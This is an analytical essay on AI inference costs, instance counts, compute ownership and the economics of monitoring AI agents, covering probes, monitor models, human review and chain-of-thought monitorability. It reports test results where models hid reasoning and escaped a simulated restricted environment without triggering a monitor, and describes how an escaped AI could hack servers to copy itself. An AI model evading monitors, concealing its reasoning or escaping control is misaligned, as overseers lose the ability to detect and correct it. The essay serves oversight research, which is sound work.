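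Stolen access is harder to recognise because the account is genuine. Anthropic describes a hacker who stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check at sign-up would not have stopped this, because the account's real owner would have passed it. A sudden change in the account's usage might have revealed the theft.

### What a copy loses

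Epoch AI's warning that distilled models tend to be brittle also applies to measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones. If open models do disproportionately well on benchmarks, a three-month lag on an index could be much longer in ordinary work.

Experience with open models is mixed. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its scores in January 2025. They say GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. But users' impressions, like benchmark scores, can mislead. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Some users may therefore have credited Kimi with Claude's work, though this can't affect anyone who downloads the weights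 and runs them.

The brittleness of a copied model protects against some attackers more than others. Suppose a closed model succeeds at a break-in 20% of the time at $10 an attempt, and a cheap copy succeeds 5% of the time at $1. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of success needs 11 attempts with the closed model, for $110, or 45 with the copy, for $45. The copy is the better buy for this attacker, who can tell when a break-in works, but not for someone designing a biological weapon, who usually can't tell which attempt worked.

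A distilled model also loses its teacher's safeguards. In Anthropic's research, such a model could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject, because it had acquired the teacher's general reasoning. A provider that blocks only dangerous requests would therefore not prevent others from distilling a dangerous model.

### A test of how much survives

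Anthropic's two SWE-bench scores don't by themselves show how much either student gained, since that depends on what it could do before. A government testing institute could measure this with the cooperation of one developer. It would test a student before and after distillation and calculate the share of the teacher's advantage that the student acquired:

R = (S − B) / (T − B)

B is the student's score before distillation, S its score afterwards and T the teacher's score. The institute would calculate R separately for public benchmarks and for new, private tasks. These would include long agent jobs with unfamiliar tools and misleading error messages, which are likely to expose a brittle model. The results might look like this:

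| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 50% | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| New private tasks | 30% | 45% | 70% | 38% |

The institute would train separate student models on final answers, summaries and full reasoning, using 10,000, 100,000 and a million examples of each, to find out how many exchanges a provider can let through before someone could train a useful copy. If 100,000 summaries were enough, hiding the reasoning and blocking 99% of a large campaign would achieve little. If the student needed a million examples of full reasoning, the current defences might work. The institute should keep the weights secure and test dangerous abilities only on practice networks and similar substitutes.

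It could also run the private tasks on every major open-weight model on release day and compare the results with its records for closed models. If an open model was three months behind on public indexes but a year behind on the private tasks, metering closed services would protect against misuse for much longer than three months. If the model was three months behind on both, a regulator would have about that long before anyone with a rented server could use the same ability unobserved.

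## How many instances can run at once

A price that shuts out a small buyer doesn't stop a large company from running millions of instances. The number that can run at once is

n = K / k

where K is the total capacity available for inference and k is the capacity that one instance uses. If the world's chips can generate 500 million tokens a second and each instance writes 50, then 10 million can run. High running costs mean a large k, but n still grows if companies add capacity faster than k rises.

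### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

Karnofsky's scenario of an AI population large enough to defeat humanity depends on two numbers in the notes to his original Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The two numbers are 10^30 FLOP to train the first human-level system and 10^14 FLOP a second to run it. He adapted them from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates AI's computing needs from comparisons with biology. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 317 million years. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

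To find out how many copies could run at once, one also needs the length of the training run:

n = F / (T × c)

F is the training compute, T is the training time in seconds, and c is the number of operations per second that one copy needs. A shorter training run requires more chips, which can then run more copies. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | F (FLOP) | c (FLOP per second) | T | Copies at once |
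|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Karnofsky's inputs, one-year training run) | 10^30 | 10^14 | 1 year | 317 million |
| Shorter training run | 10^30 | 10^14 | 3 months | 1.3 billion |
| Training compute that Cotra expected to be available in 2036 | 10^29 | 10^14 | 1 year | 32 million |
| Cotra's central estimate of running compute | 10^30 | 10^15 | 1 year | 32 million |
| 100 times more inference per copy | 10^30 | 10^16 | 1 year | 3.2 million |
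| Training compute of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | 1 year | 160,000 |

The size of the training run makes the biggest difference. Karnofsky assumes a run of 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times larger than the one for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, a run of the size Karnofsky assumes would come around 2030.

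Scaling up training raises both F and c. Ord estimates that a model trained with ten times more compute takes only about three times as much compute to run, so a developer that improves its models this way can run about three times as many copies on the chips that trained the new model. If the developer relies on extra inference instead, c rises while F stays the same, and the number of copies falls. Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies therefore depends on AI reaching human level mainly through training. He adds that Cotra's central estimates would have given him even more copies, though at a later date.

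### Fewer copies or slower copies

Amodei's 2024 estimate of "millions" is far lower than Karnofsky's, but it is for instances that work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he repeated both figures in *The Adolescence of Technology* and said that the computing clusters projected for about 2027 could run that many instances. Three million instances working at ten times human speed, for example, would do as much work in a day as 30 million people. At 100 times human speed, they would do as much as 300 million people, which matches Karnofsky's number.

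The estimate for today's models is also in the millions. A model with 40 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second does about 4 × 10^12 operations a second. If it was trained for a year with as much compute as Grok 4, the chips used to train it could do the arithmetic for about 4 million copies at once. Long contexts and idle processors would lower that number considerably.

If n copies each work at s times human speed, they do the work of n × s people. Ord's hundredfold increase in inference therefore cuts the work done per day to 1% whether it lowers n or s. Ord adds that AI systems that reach human-level intelligence through inference scaling may be slower than people. Estimates should include both numbers. For example, *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario by a group of AI forecasters, projects that 6% of one company's compute will run a million copies at 50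 times human speed, which would do the work of 50 million people.

Halving the number of copies has the same effect as halving their speed only when the copies can divide the work. If a project would take 300 days at human speed and its steps must be done in order, one copy at 100 times human speed finishes it in three days, while 100 copies at human speed still take 300. In a report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that this could hold back even fully automated AI research, because millions of virtual researchers would have to divide, coordinate and recombine their work. A developer that needs results quickly would therefore prefer fewer, faster copies, although each token then costs more, as Erdil's model shows.

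### What counts as one worker

Estimates for a single company differ widely even when they assume the same hardware. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from the chips OpenAI used for inference in 2025, which had the combined computing power of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s. Data on hardware and on ChatGPT messages both suggest that GPT-5 could generate around 19 trillion tokens a day. That is enough for about 4.4 million instances, each generating 50 tokens a second around the clock. How many human workers these instances equal depends on the definition of a day's work.

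| Measure of one worker's day | Workers on OpenAI's hardware |
|---|---|
| Human thinking at 380 words a minute for 8 hours, about 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take a person 8 hours, 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Operations in a human brain, at 10^15 a second | About 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the first two measures into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The second measure is the most useful because it is based on tasks the model did, though these were all software tasks. The third depends on a very uncertain figure for the brain and is weak evidence of how efficiently a language model works. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, so none of the three measures implies that OpenAI could have replaced millions of employees.

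Epoch AI also assumed that chips serving a model reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed, because they often wait for data from memory. Karnofsky's calculation leaves this out. If inference used the chips a quarter as efficiently as training did, his 317 million copies would fall to about 79 million.

### How context length changes the count

A more direct method is to work out how many tokens the world's chips can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) did this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated the time needed for arithmetic and memory access, then adjusted its estimates to fit 111 measured runs. Dividing its estimates of total output by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed it considered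 acceptable to users, gives a rough number of instances.

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Context length alone changes the number of instances that can run at once by a factor of 40. In Epoch AI's simplified model, before the adjustment, a rack of 72 GB200 chips stops gaining efficiency at about 870 simultaneous users with 8,000 input tokens each, and at about 130 users with 25,000 tokens each.

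The last row is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treated each request as a single turn, so the chips process all 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 tokens of output. A provider that caches the conversation can skip most of that work. But Epoch AI also thinks that some frontier models are considerably larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same chips could run fewer instances of them.

The number of instances that can run at once will rise as new chips arrive. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases its estimate on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. According to Epoch AI, memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents that use efficient open models. For comparison, the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according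 to *Counting AGIs*, a post on LessWrong. Delays in building data centres could postpone the increase in agents.

### Capacity against use per task

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported 4.6-fold yearly growth in the capacity for running agents, alongside 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity. The first figure comes from an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Agents with long contexts depend heavily on memory, so counting operations alone would have missed much of the growth.

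If the number of instances was n₀ at the start of the year, it becomes

n₁ = n₀ × g / u

where g is the growth in capacity and u the growth in inference per task, assuming that each task takes as long as before. With g at 4.6, the results are:

| Growth in inference per task | Instances after a year, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 times |
| 2-fold | 2.3 times |
| 4.6-fold | Unchanged |
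| 10-fold | 46% |
| 100-fold | 4.6% |

If a new generation of models needs ten times more inference per task, the number of instances falls by more than half in the first year. But if capacity grows as fast the next year and use per task doesn't rise further, the number reaches 2.1 times the original. Capacity growth offsets even the hundredfold increase in Ord's example in about three years, or almost five at the slower 2.6-fold rate. Running costs therefore keep numbers down only if inference per task keeps rising about as fast as capacity. The cost of a given capability also falls, since an older task needs less inference each year, and this allows more instances to run.

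Anthropic's spending gives a rough check on Amodei's "millions". The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At $13 an hour, the price of a typical agent session with Fable 5.2, $10 billion would pay for about 350,000 agents running nonstop for the quarter. Anthropic's own cost per agent is probably lower than the price, which would raise the number, but some of the money goes to training, which would reduce it. If capacity grew 4.6-fold over the following year and usage per agent stayed the same, the number would reach about 1.6 million in late 2027. That fits Amodei's date, though his instances would also have to be much faster than today's to do the work he describes.

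Many instances can be running even when computing power is short. In spring 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that unit costs were falling but use was rising faster, so total spending kept climbing. The largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion that year and still weren't buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. Under those conditions, customers may find AI scarce because every chip is busy, even while more instances run than ever before.

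In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, but warned that its growth might not continue. Even if spending stopped rising, companies would keep adding to their existing chips, and each new generation of chips would do more per dollar.

### Who has the capacity

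Five developers used perhaps two-fifths of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which combine chips used for research, training and inference.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
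| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide if new chips take a quarter of a year to install, or 12 million if they take half a year. The five developers would have about half of the 12 million.

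Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and Meta about a tenth, but both also use it for other purposes, such as choosing what to show on social media. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A government that wanted to limit the number of frontier instances would therefore have to deal with both the developers and the companies that rent computing power to them.

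OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading renters of AI compute, are gaining share. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, and growth at that pace would require far more investment. Still, inference could become more centralised in this way while the number of instances grows quickly.

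A single data centre can already run a large number of instances. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025. If its chips served Kimi K2.6 as efficiently as those in the May estimate, Colossus 2 could run roughly 3 million instances with the longest contexts and 100 million with the shortest. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in northern China, has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, according to Epoch AI.

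Computing capacity outside the leading companies also matters, because an escaped AI could try to use it. Karnofsky considers a world in which people deliberately give human-level AI only a small share of the available computing power. He borrows Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could hack into a few servers, recruit people to rent more, and earn money to run further copies. A high running cost would slow this down, since each copy would need more chips and more income. But limiting how many instances developers run would still leave other chips on which the AI could copy itself.

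### Figures that would replace the estimates

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its capacity over time in electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its compute in 2025 went about equally to research and inference, according to reported figures that Epoch AI used. Outsiders could estimate how many instances a gigawatt can run by using AA-AgentPerf, a test described in Artificial Analysis' *All articles*. It replays real coding-agent sessions on a system and finds the most agents the system can serve at once at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of measured power. If the result were 500 agents per megawatt, half of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could run 475,000 agents.

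Google's reported token total gives only a wide range for the number of instances. The company reported serving about 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its services in 2026, probably including input. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, as Epoch AI assumes, about 130 million of those are output, enough for 3.8 million instances at 35 tokens a second. If there are a hundred, as in the Fable 5.2 test, the same total is enough for only about 340,000 instances. Companies would have to report new input, cached input and output separately to narrow the range.

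The most useful disclosure would be a direct count of the instances running at once, on average and at peak. Providers could break it down by model and effort level, and by whether customers or their own staff are running the instances. They could also report the share of chips they use for inference and how quickly they could move the rest over from research. A reviewer could then see how many instances need checking today and how many more could appear within days.

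## Whether monitoring depends on there being few instances

Overseers need to know what AI instances are doing as well as how many are running. Whether having fewer instances makes this easier depends on the safeguard. Software that checks an AI's output needs computing power in proportion to that output, so checking can expand as output grows. Human reviewers, however, can read only a limited number of transcripts a day. Logs and account bans are available only where a provider runs the model.

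The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor is the model, simpler classifier or person that does the checking. Monitoring overhead is the cost of the monitor as a share of the cost of the inference it checks.

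If the price of a run falls 13-fold in a year, as in Epoch AI's estimate, and customers spend the same amount, they will buy 13 times as many runs.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Effect of 13 times more runs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | A little arithmetic per token | Same share of inference cost | Whoever runs the model |
| Monitor model | Compute to read what the instance writes | Same share, if the monitor gets cheaper at the same pace | Whoever can see the transcript |
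| Human review | Staff time for each flagged run | 13 times more staff, or a flag rate 13 times lower | Whoever can see the transcript |
| Logs | Storage | 13 times more storage, which is still cheap | Whoever runs the model |
| Account bans | Investigating accounts | More investigations, if offenders multiply too | Whoever sells access |

### What automated monitoring costs

The best published figures on how much compute monitoring takes come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve a model, and that the January 2026 version adds about 1%.

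In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain where the saving came from. Their first change raised the system's cost by half. The old version checked questions and answers separately, and attackers had learned to get answers that looked harmless on their own, so the researchers replaced it with one classifier that judges each answer together with its question.

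They then split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The overhead is

m = a + e × b

where a is the cost of the first check, e the share of traffic it passes on, and b the cost of the second check, with both costs measured against the inference being watched. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the overhead was about 0.43b. In the final version, the first stage costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5%, which makes the overhead about 0.055b, or one-eighth as much. The measured saving was also about eightfold.

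The new first stage is a linear probe. As a model produces each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. The model needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the computation. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need 8 billion operations, about 15% as many as the model.

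A probe this simple can give a high score because of a single odd token, so in training the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time. That way, only a consistent signal counts as harmful. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines its score with the classifier's. This works well because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

| System | Compute relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real queries refused |
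|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cheapest system was also the hardest to break, but its score is based on only one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts, so it could easily have been higher or lower. The results also apply to a narrow task. The classifiers look for answers about a few kinds of weapon, and a page or two of text is often enough to recognise such an answer. An agent that goes beyond its instructions in the middle of a long software job may take no single step that looks wrong on its own, so a monitor may have to follow the whole job.

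### What the companies monitor now

OpenAI uses a longer sequence of checks for its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: activation probes, a model that reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. Staff respond to what remains. The company monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated test environments for models in research, close monitoring of models that staff use, and protection against misuse and misalignment once customers have access.

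Anthropic uses classifiers on the models it sells, including some that check each request to Fable 5, and an automated system to monitor agents on its internal platform. Outside testers have found gaps in one leading developer's internal monitoring, so we can't judge how much a developer's monitoring systems catch from a list of them.

The purpose of layers is to save the expensive checks for the runs most likely to need them. Suppose a company has a million runs a day, and that each layer passes on only what it finds suspicious:

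| Layer | Runs checked | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| Reviewing model | 50,000 | 4% |
| Investigative agent | 2,000 | 10% |
| Automated investigation | 200 | 25% |
| People | 50 | |

Two people could review the cases in the last row at 15 minutes each. But every layer can discard a real problem. If each of the four passes on 90% of the dangerous runs it receives, only 66% of them reach a person. A company can catch more by having the early layers pass on more runs, but it then pays for more of the expensive checks.

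### When the monitor has to match the agent

Probes and small classifiers take little compute to run because they are much simpler than the model they monitor, but they may not be enough for monitoring agents. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says developers typically have one frontier agent review another's actions and written reasoning.

The cost of monitoring depends mostly on how often the monitor reads the transcript. The agent from the first section writes 180,000 tokens in 180 steps and costs about $29 an hour at GPT-6 Astra's prices. A monitor with the same prices could read the transcript once, at the end of the hour. Reading 190,000 tokens and writing a 5,000-token report would cost $2.15, an overhead of about 7%, but the report would come too late to prevent any damage during that hour.

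To stop a harmful action in time, the monitor has to check every step before the agent carries it out. Even with caching, it has to reread the growing conversation 180 times, as the agent does. If it writes a 200-token verdict at each step, the hour costs about $22, an overhead of about 75%. A developer can reduce the overhead by checking only the steps that could do harm, such as sending a file out of the company, and letting the agent read and calculate without checks.

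In either case, the overhead is a ratio, so it stays the same whether a thousand instances are running or ten million. Monitoring changes the earlier formula for the number of instances, n = K / k, to

n = K / (k × (1 + m))

Chips that could run 10 million unmonitored instances could run 5.7 million if monitoring added 75% to the compute per instance, and 5 million if each instance had a monitor that used as much compute as it did. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth described earlier, capacity doubles in about five and a half months, so even the heavier monitoring would delay growth in a developer's number of instances by less than half a year. A developer could therefore monitor millions of instances this heavily, but a competitor that didn't could run twice as many on the same chips.

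*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) tested many models as monitors of GPT-5 Thinking. Larger models generally did better, and reasoning models improved when they had more compute to think about each case. A developer can therefore choose, to some extent, between a strong monitor and a weaker one that thinks for longer. The weaker monitor may be preferable if the developer trusts it more, because a strong monitor that is a copy of the agent could share the agent's faults.

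A capable monitor can still miss violations. AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is about AI companies using their own models to develop the next ones. According to the German summary in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations when it monitored another model, and 51% when it could also see that model's written reasoning. This is surprising because monitors in OpenAI's 2025 tests did much better with the reasoning than without it. Perhaps the reasoning contained plausible excuses that the monitor accepted. If so, a developer might do better to have one monitor judge the actions alone and another read the reasoning.

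Even a monitor with a constant error rate lets more through as the number of runs grows. The number of missed violations is

M = N × v × q

where N is the number of runs, v the share that contain a violation, and q the share of violations the monitor misses. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a violation and the monitor misses 19% of them. With a million runs a day, it misses 19. With 13 million, it misses 247, and q would have to fall to about 1.5% to bring the number back to 19.

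The number of missed violations is a better argument for keeping instances few than the cost of monitoring is. A company can tolerate 247 missed violations if a typical one is an agent deleting the wrong file and the AI does 13 times more useful work. But if one missed violation could let a model copy its weights to an outside computer, the total matters more than the rate. Adding a second monitor that also misses 19% of violations would reduce the share missed to 3.6% if the two monitors' errors were independent, but similar models will often overlook the same violations.

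### How much people can review

Human review is the safeguard that large numbers strain most directly. The number of reviewers needed each day is

R = N × f × t / h

where f is the share of runs that the automated system flags, t the time a person needs for each, and h the length of the working day. With a million runs a day, 0.1% of them flagged, 15 minutes per case and an eight-hour day, a company needs about 31 reviewers. With 13 times as many runs, it needs about 406. If it keeps the original 31, it has to reduce the flag rate 13-fold, to about 0.008%.

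A large company could still afford the staff, but they would make up a larger share of the cost. Suppose a run costs $1 and a reviewer costs $60 an hour. Each flagged run then costs $15 to review, which adds 1.5 cents, or 1.5%, to the cost of the average run. Once a run costs a thirteenth as much, the same review adds almost 20%. After another year of prices falling at the same rate, review would cost more than two and a half times as much as the AI. Human review becomes relatively more expensive because wages don't fall with the price of tokens.

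The classifiers' figures show why companies automate the middle stages. At a million exchanges a day, a company would need about 1,700 people to review the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalates, but only 16 to review the 0.05% that the system refuses.

At least one company already leaves most flagged cases unread. According to ai-monitor's summary, AISI wrote that about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. AISI also wrote that an automated system had flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and that people had read about 50 of them. At 15 minutes each, one person could read 50 transcripts in less than two working days, but would need about 3,100 working days to read all 100,000. The summary doesn't state the period these counts cover, so we can't tell from them how many reviewers Anthropic would need to keep up.

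Reading 50 may be reasonable if the system ranks the cases well. The quality of the ranking matters far more here than the number of agents. If 100 of the 100,000 transcripts contained a serious problem and people chose 50 at random, they would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of them. If the system put the worst cases first, they might see dozens.

The people who assign work to agents can also supervise it, but they have more and more of it to follow. ai-monitor cites an OpenAI figure that each OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who did nothing but check this work would have about 80 minutes for every eight hours of it.

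A fixed number of reviewers is enough for one important job, which is measuring how often things go wrong. They can do this by reading a random sample of runs, including ones that no monitor flagged. By the same arithmetic as for outside tests, if they found no violations in 3,000 runs, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 runs contains a violation they would have recognised. This holds whether the sample is drawn from a million runs or 13 million. Reading the sample takes 750 hours, or about 94 working days for one person. It won't catch a rare attack in time, but it can show whether the automated monitors are missing something common.

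### Spending heavily on a few actions

A developer that checks every action thoroughly may lose customers to a cheaper competitor. One proposal for avoiding this is to save the most expensive checks for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe. If a share s of actions costs x times the normal amount, the added cost is

s × (x − 1)

Spending 100 times as much on 0.1% of actions raises the total bill by 9.9%. The extra money could pay for several different monitors, or for a slower model that the developer has tested more carefully or designed to be more transparent.

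The 10% figure assumes a nearly perfect selector of critical actions. Suppose 0.1% of actions are critical and an automated selector finds all of them but also wrongly selects 1% of the rest. About 1.1% of actions then get the expensive treatment, and the bill more than doubles. A selector that is too strict leaves some critical actions with only the ordinary checks. A developer should therefore expect to pay more or miss some critical actions.

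Developers can make it easier to choose which actions to check by limiting what most agents can do. Companies do the same when they give only a few employees access to the bank account and require everyone else to send a request. An AI developer could let thousands of agents write code but allow only a handful to change the training of the next model or release software to customers. Each request to those few agents would then get the expensive checks. Nobody would have to predict which of a million actions will turn out to be critical, but this approach depends on the limits on the other agents holding.

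The proposal addresses some of the harms that a high price doesn't address. Concentrating checks on critical actions suits cases such as a single dangerous request or a change to a power grid's control software. It suits a fraud against a million people less well, because no single message stands out as critical.

A fixed multiple of the inference price is also a poor way to set the budget. If an action costs 10 cents, 100 times as much is $10, which buys ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If the price falls to a thirteenth of that, the same multiple buys less than a minute, even though the action could do just as much damage. A developer would do better to base the budget on the potential damage. Cheaper inference then makes the same automated checks easier to afford.

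### Reasoning that people can read

Expensive inference could also help overseers regardless of how many instances are running, if Kidd was right that long written reasoning makes models easier to oversee. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, he admitted that the text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but expected researchers to make it more accurate.

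Kidd's argument depended on developers continuing to have models reason in language. He worried about methods such as Meta's Coconut, in which a model passes its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. He doubted that outsiders would know if a company switched to such a method, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from its users.

Tests in 2025 supported the main idea. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, for example whether it cheated on a programming task. In almost every case, a monitor that could read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. The full paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, scores monitors by multiplying two rates:

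score = share of true cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

The score multiplies the share of true cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. Random guessing gets half of each right and scores 0.25. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81.

The same research suggests that a developer can make its AI easier to monitor by spending more on inference. OpenAI's researchers trained a family of models whose pre-training compute differed by a factor of up to 100. They found that a developer could often replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one that reasons for longer and is slightly less capable but much easier to monitor. They call this sacrifice a "monitorability tax". The evidence is limited, since they trained each model only once and measured capability only in mathematics,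 science and programming. Still, it gives a developer a reason to choose more expensive inference than it needs, whatever the market price.

The market has been moving towards shorter reasoning. In the FrontierMath comparison described earlier, a monitor that reads everything would have about one-eighth as much to read with the newer model, so monitoring gets cheaper along with inference. It may also get worse. The overseer loses little if the model is only repeating itself less and trying fewer dead ends, but loses evidence if the model is doing the same thinking in its activations.

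Epoch AI notes that the amount of reasoning a model can do in a single pass through its parameters, without writing anything, appears to be growing exponentially. It adds that this may require larger models, which cost more per token, so the cheapest models might keep more of their reasoning in text.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures from AISI's December findings. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems earlier models had solved this way. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may not be typical of agent work, but the results suggest that a model can now do substantial reasoning without leaving any text to inspect.

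*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Developers report the same trend. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which shows that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models.

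OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that are better at predicting text after pre-training can do more without written reasoning, and that some design changes have the same effect. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. A year earlier, OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale it then used, but warned that larger runs might change this.

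Monitoring has weakened more for some kinds of misbehaviour than for others. When AISI asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, recent models did better than older ones but still struggled to keep it out over tens of thousands of words. In another test, models tried to get out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught almost all the attempts that needed the most complicated steps. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

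The price of inference has little to do with these results. GPT-6 Astra was among the most expensive models available, and its reasoning was less revealing than that of cheaper predecessors. Kidd's argument holds when a model is expensive because it writes a lot, but not when it is expensive because it is larger and does more computation in each pass.

One way developers can compensate is to question the model after it has finished. OpenAI found that asking a model whether it had done something improper, and reading its reasoning about the question, improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. The model's final answer was less useful than the reasoning behind it. Developers need to do this only for suspicious runs. If questioning a run costs as much as the run itself and the first monitor flags 5.5% of runs, the overhead is 5.5%.

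Probes may matter more as text becomes less informative, because they work directly on the activations. Anthropic has shown that they can recognise dangerous weapons questions with almost no extra computation. It is harder to train one to recognise an agent that intends to exceed its instructions, because researchers have far fewer clear examples of such agents.

### Runs that no provider sees

These overheads apply only if whoever runs the model wants to monitor it. Someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model can leave out all the monitors, even if they run only one instance.

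The share of all harmful runs that monitors catch is the share that take place on monitored services, multiplied by the share of those that the monitors catch. Suppose monitors catch 81% of the harmful runs on their services. If 95% of harmful runs take place there, monitors catch 77% of the total. If only half do, they catch about 41%, and even perfect monitors would catch only 50%. The share on monitored services falls as a dangerous capability becomes cheap enough to run elsewhere. Better monitoring could also lower it, because the people whom providers ban have the most reason to run a model themselves.
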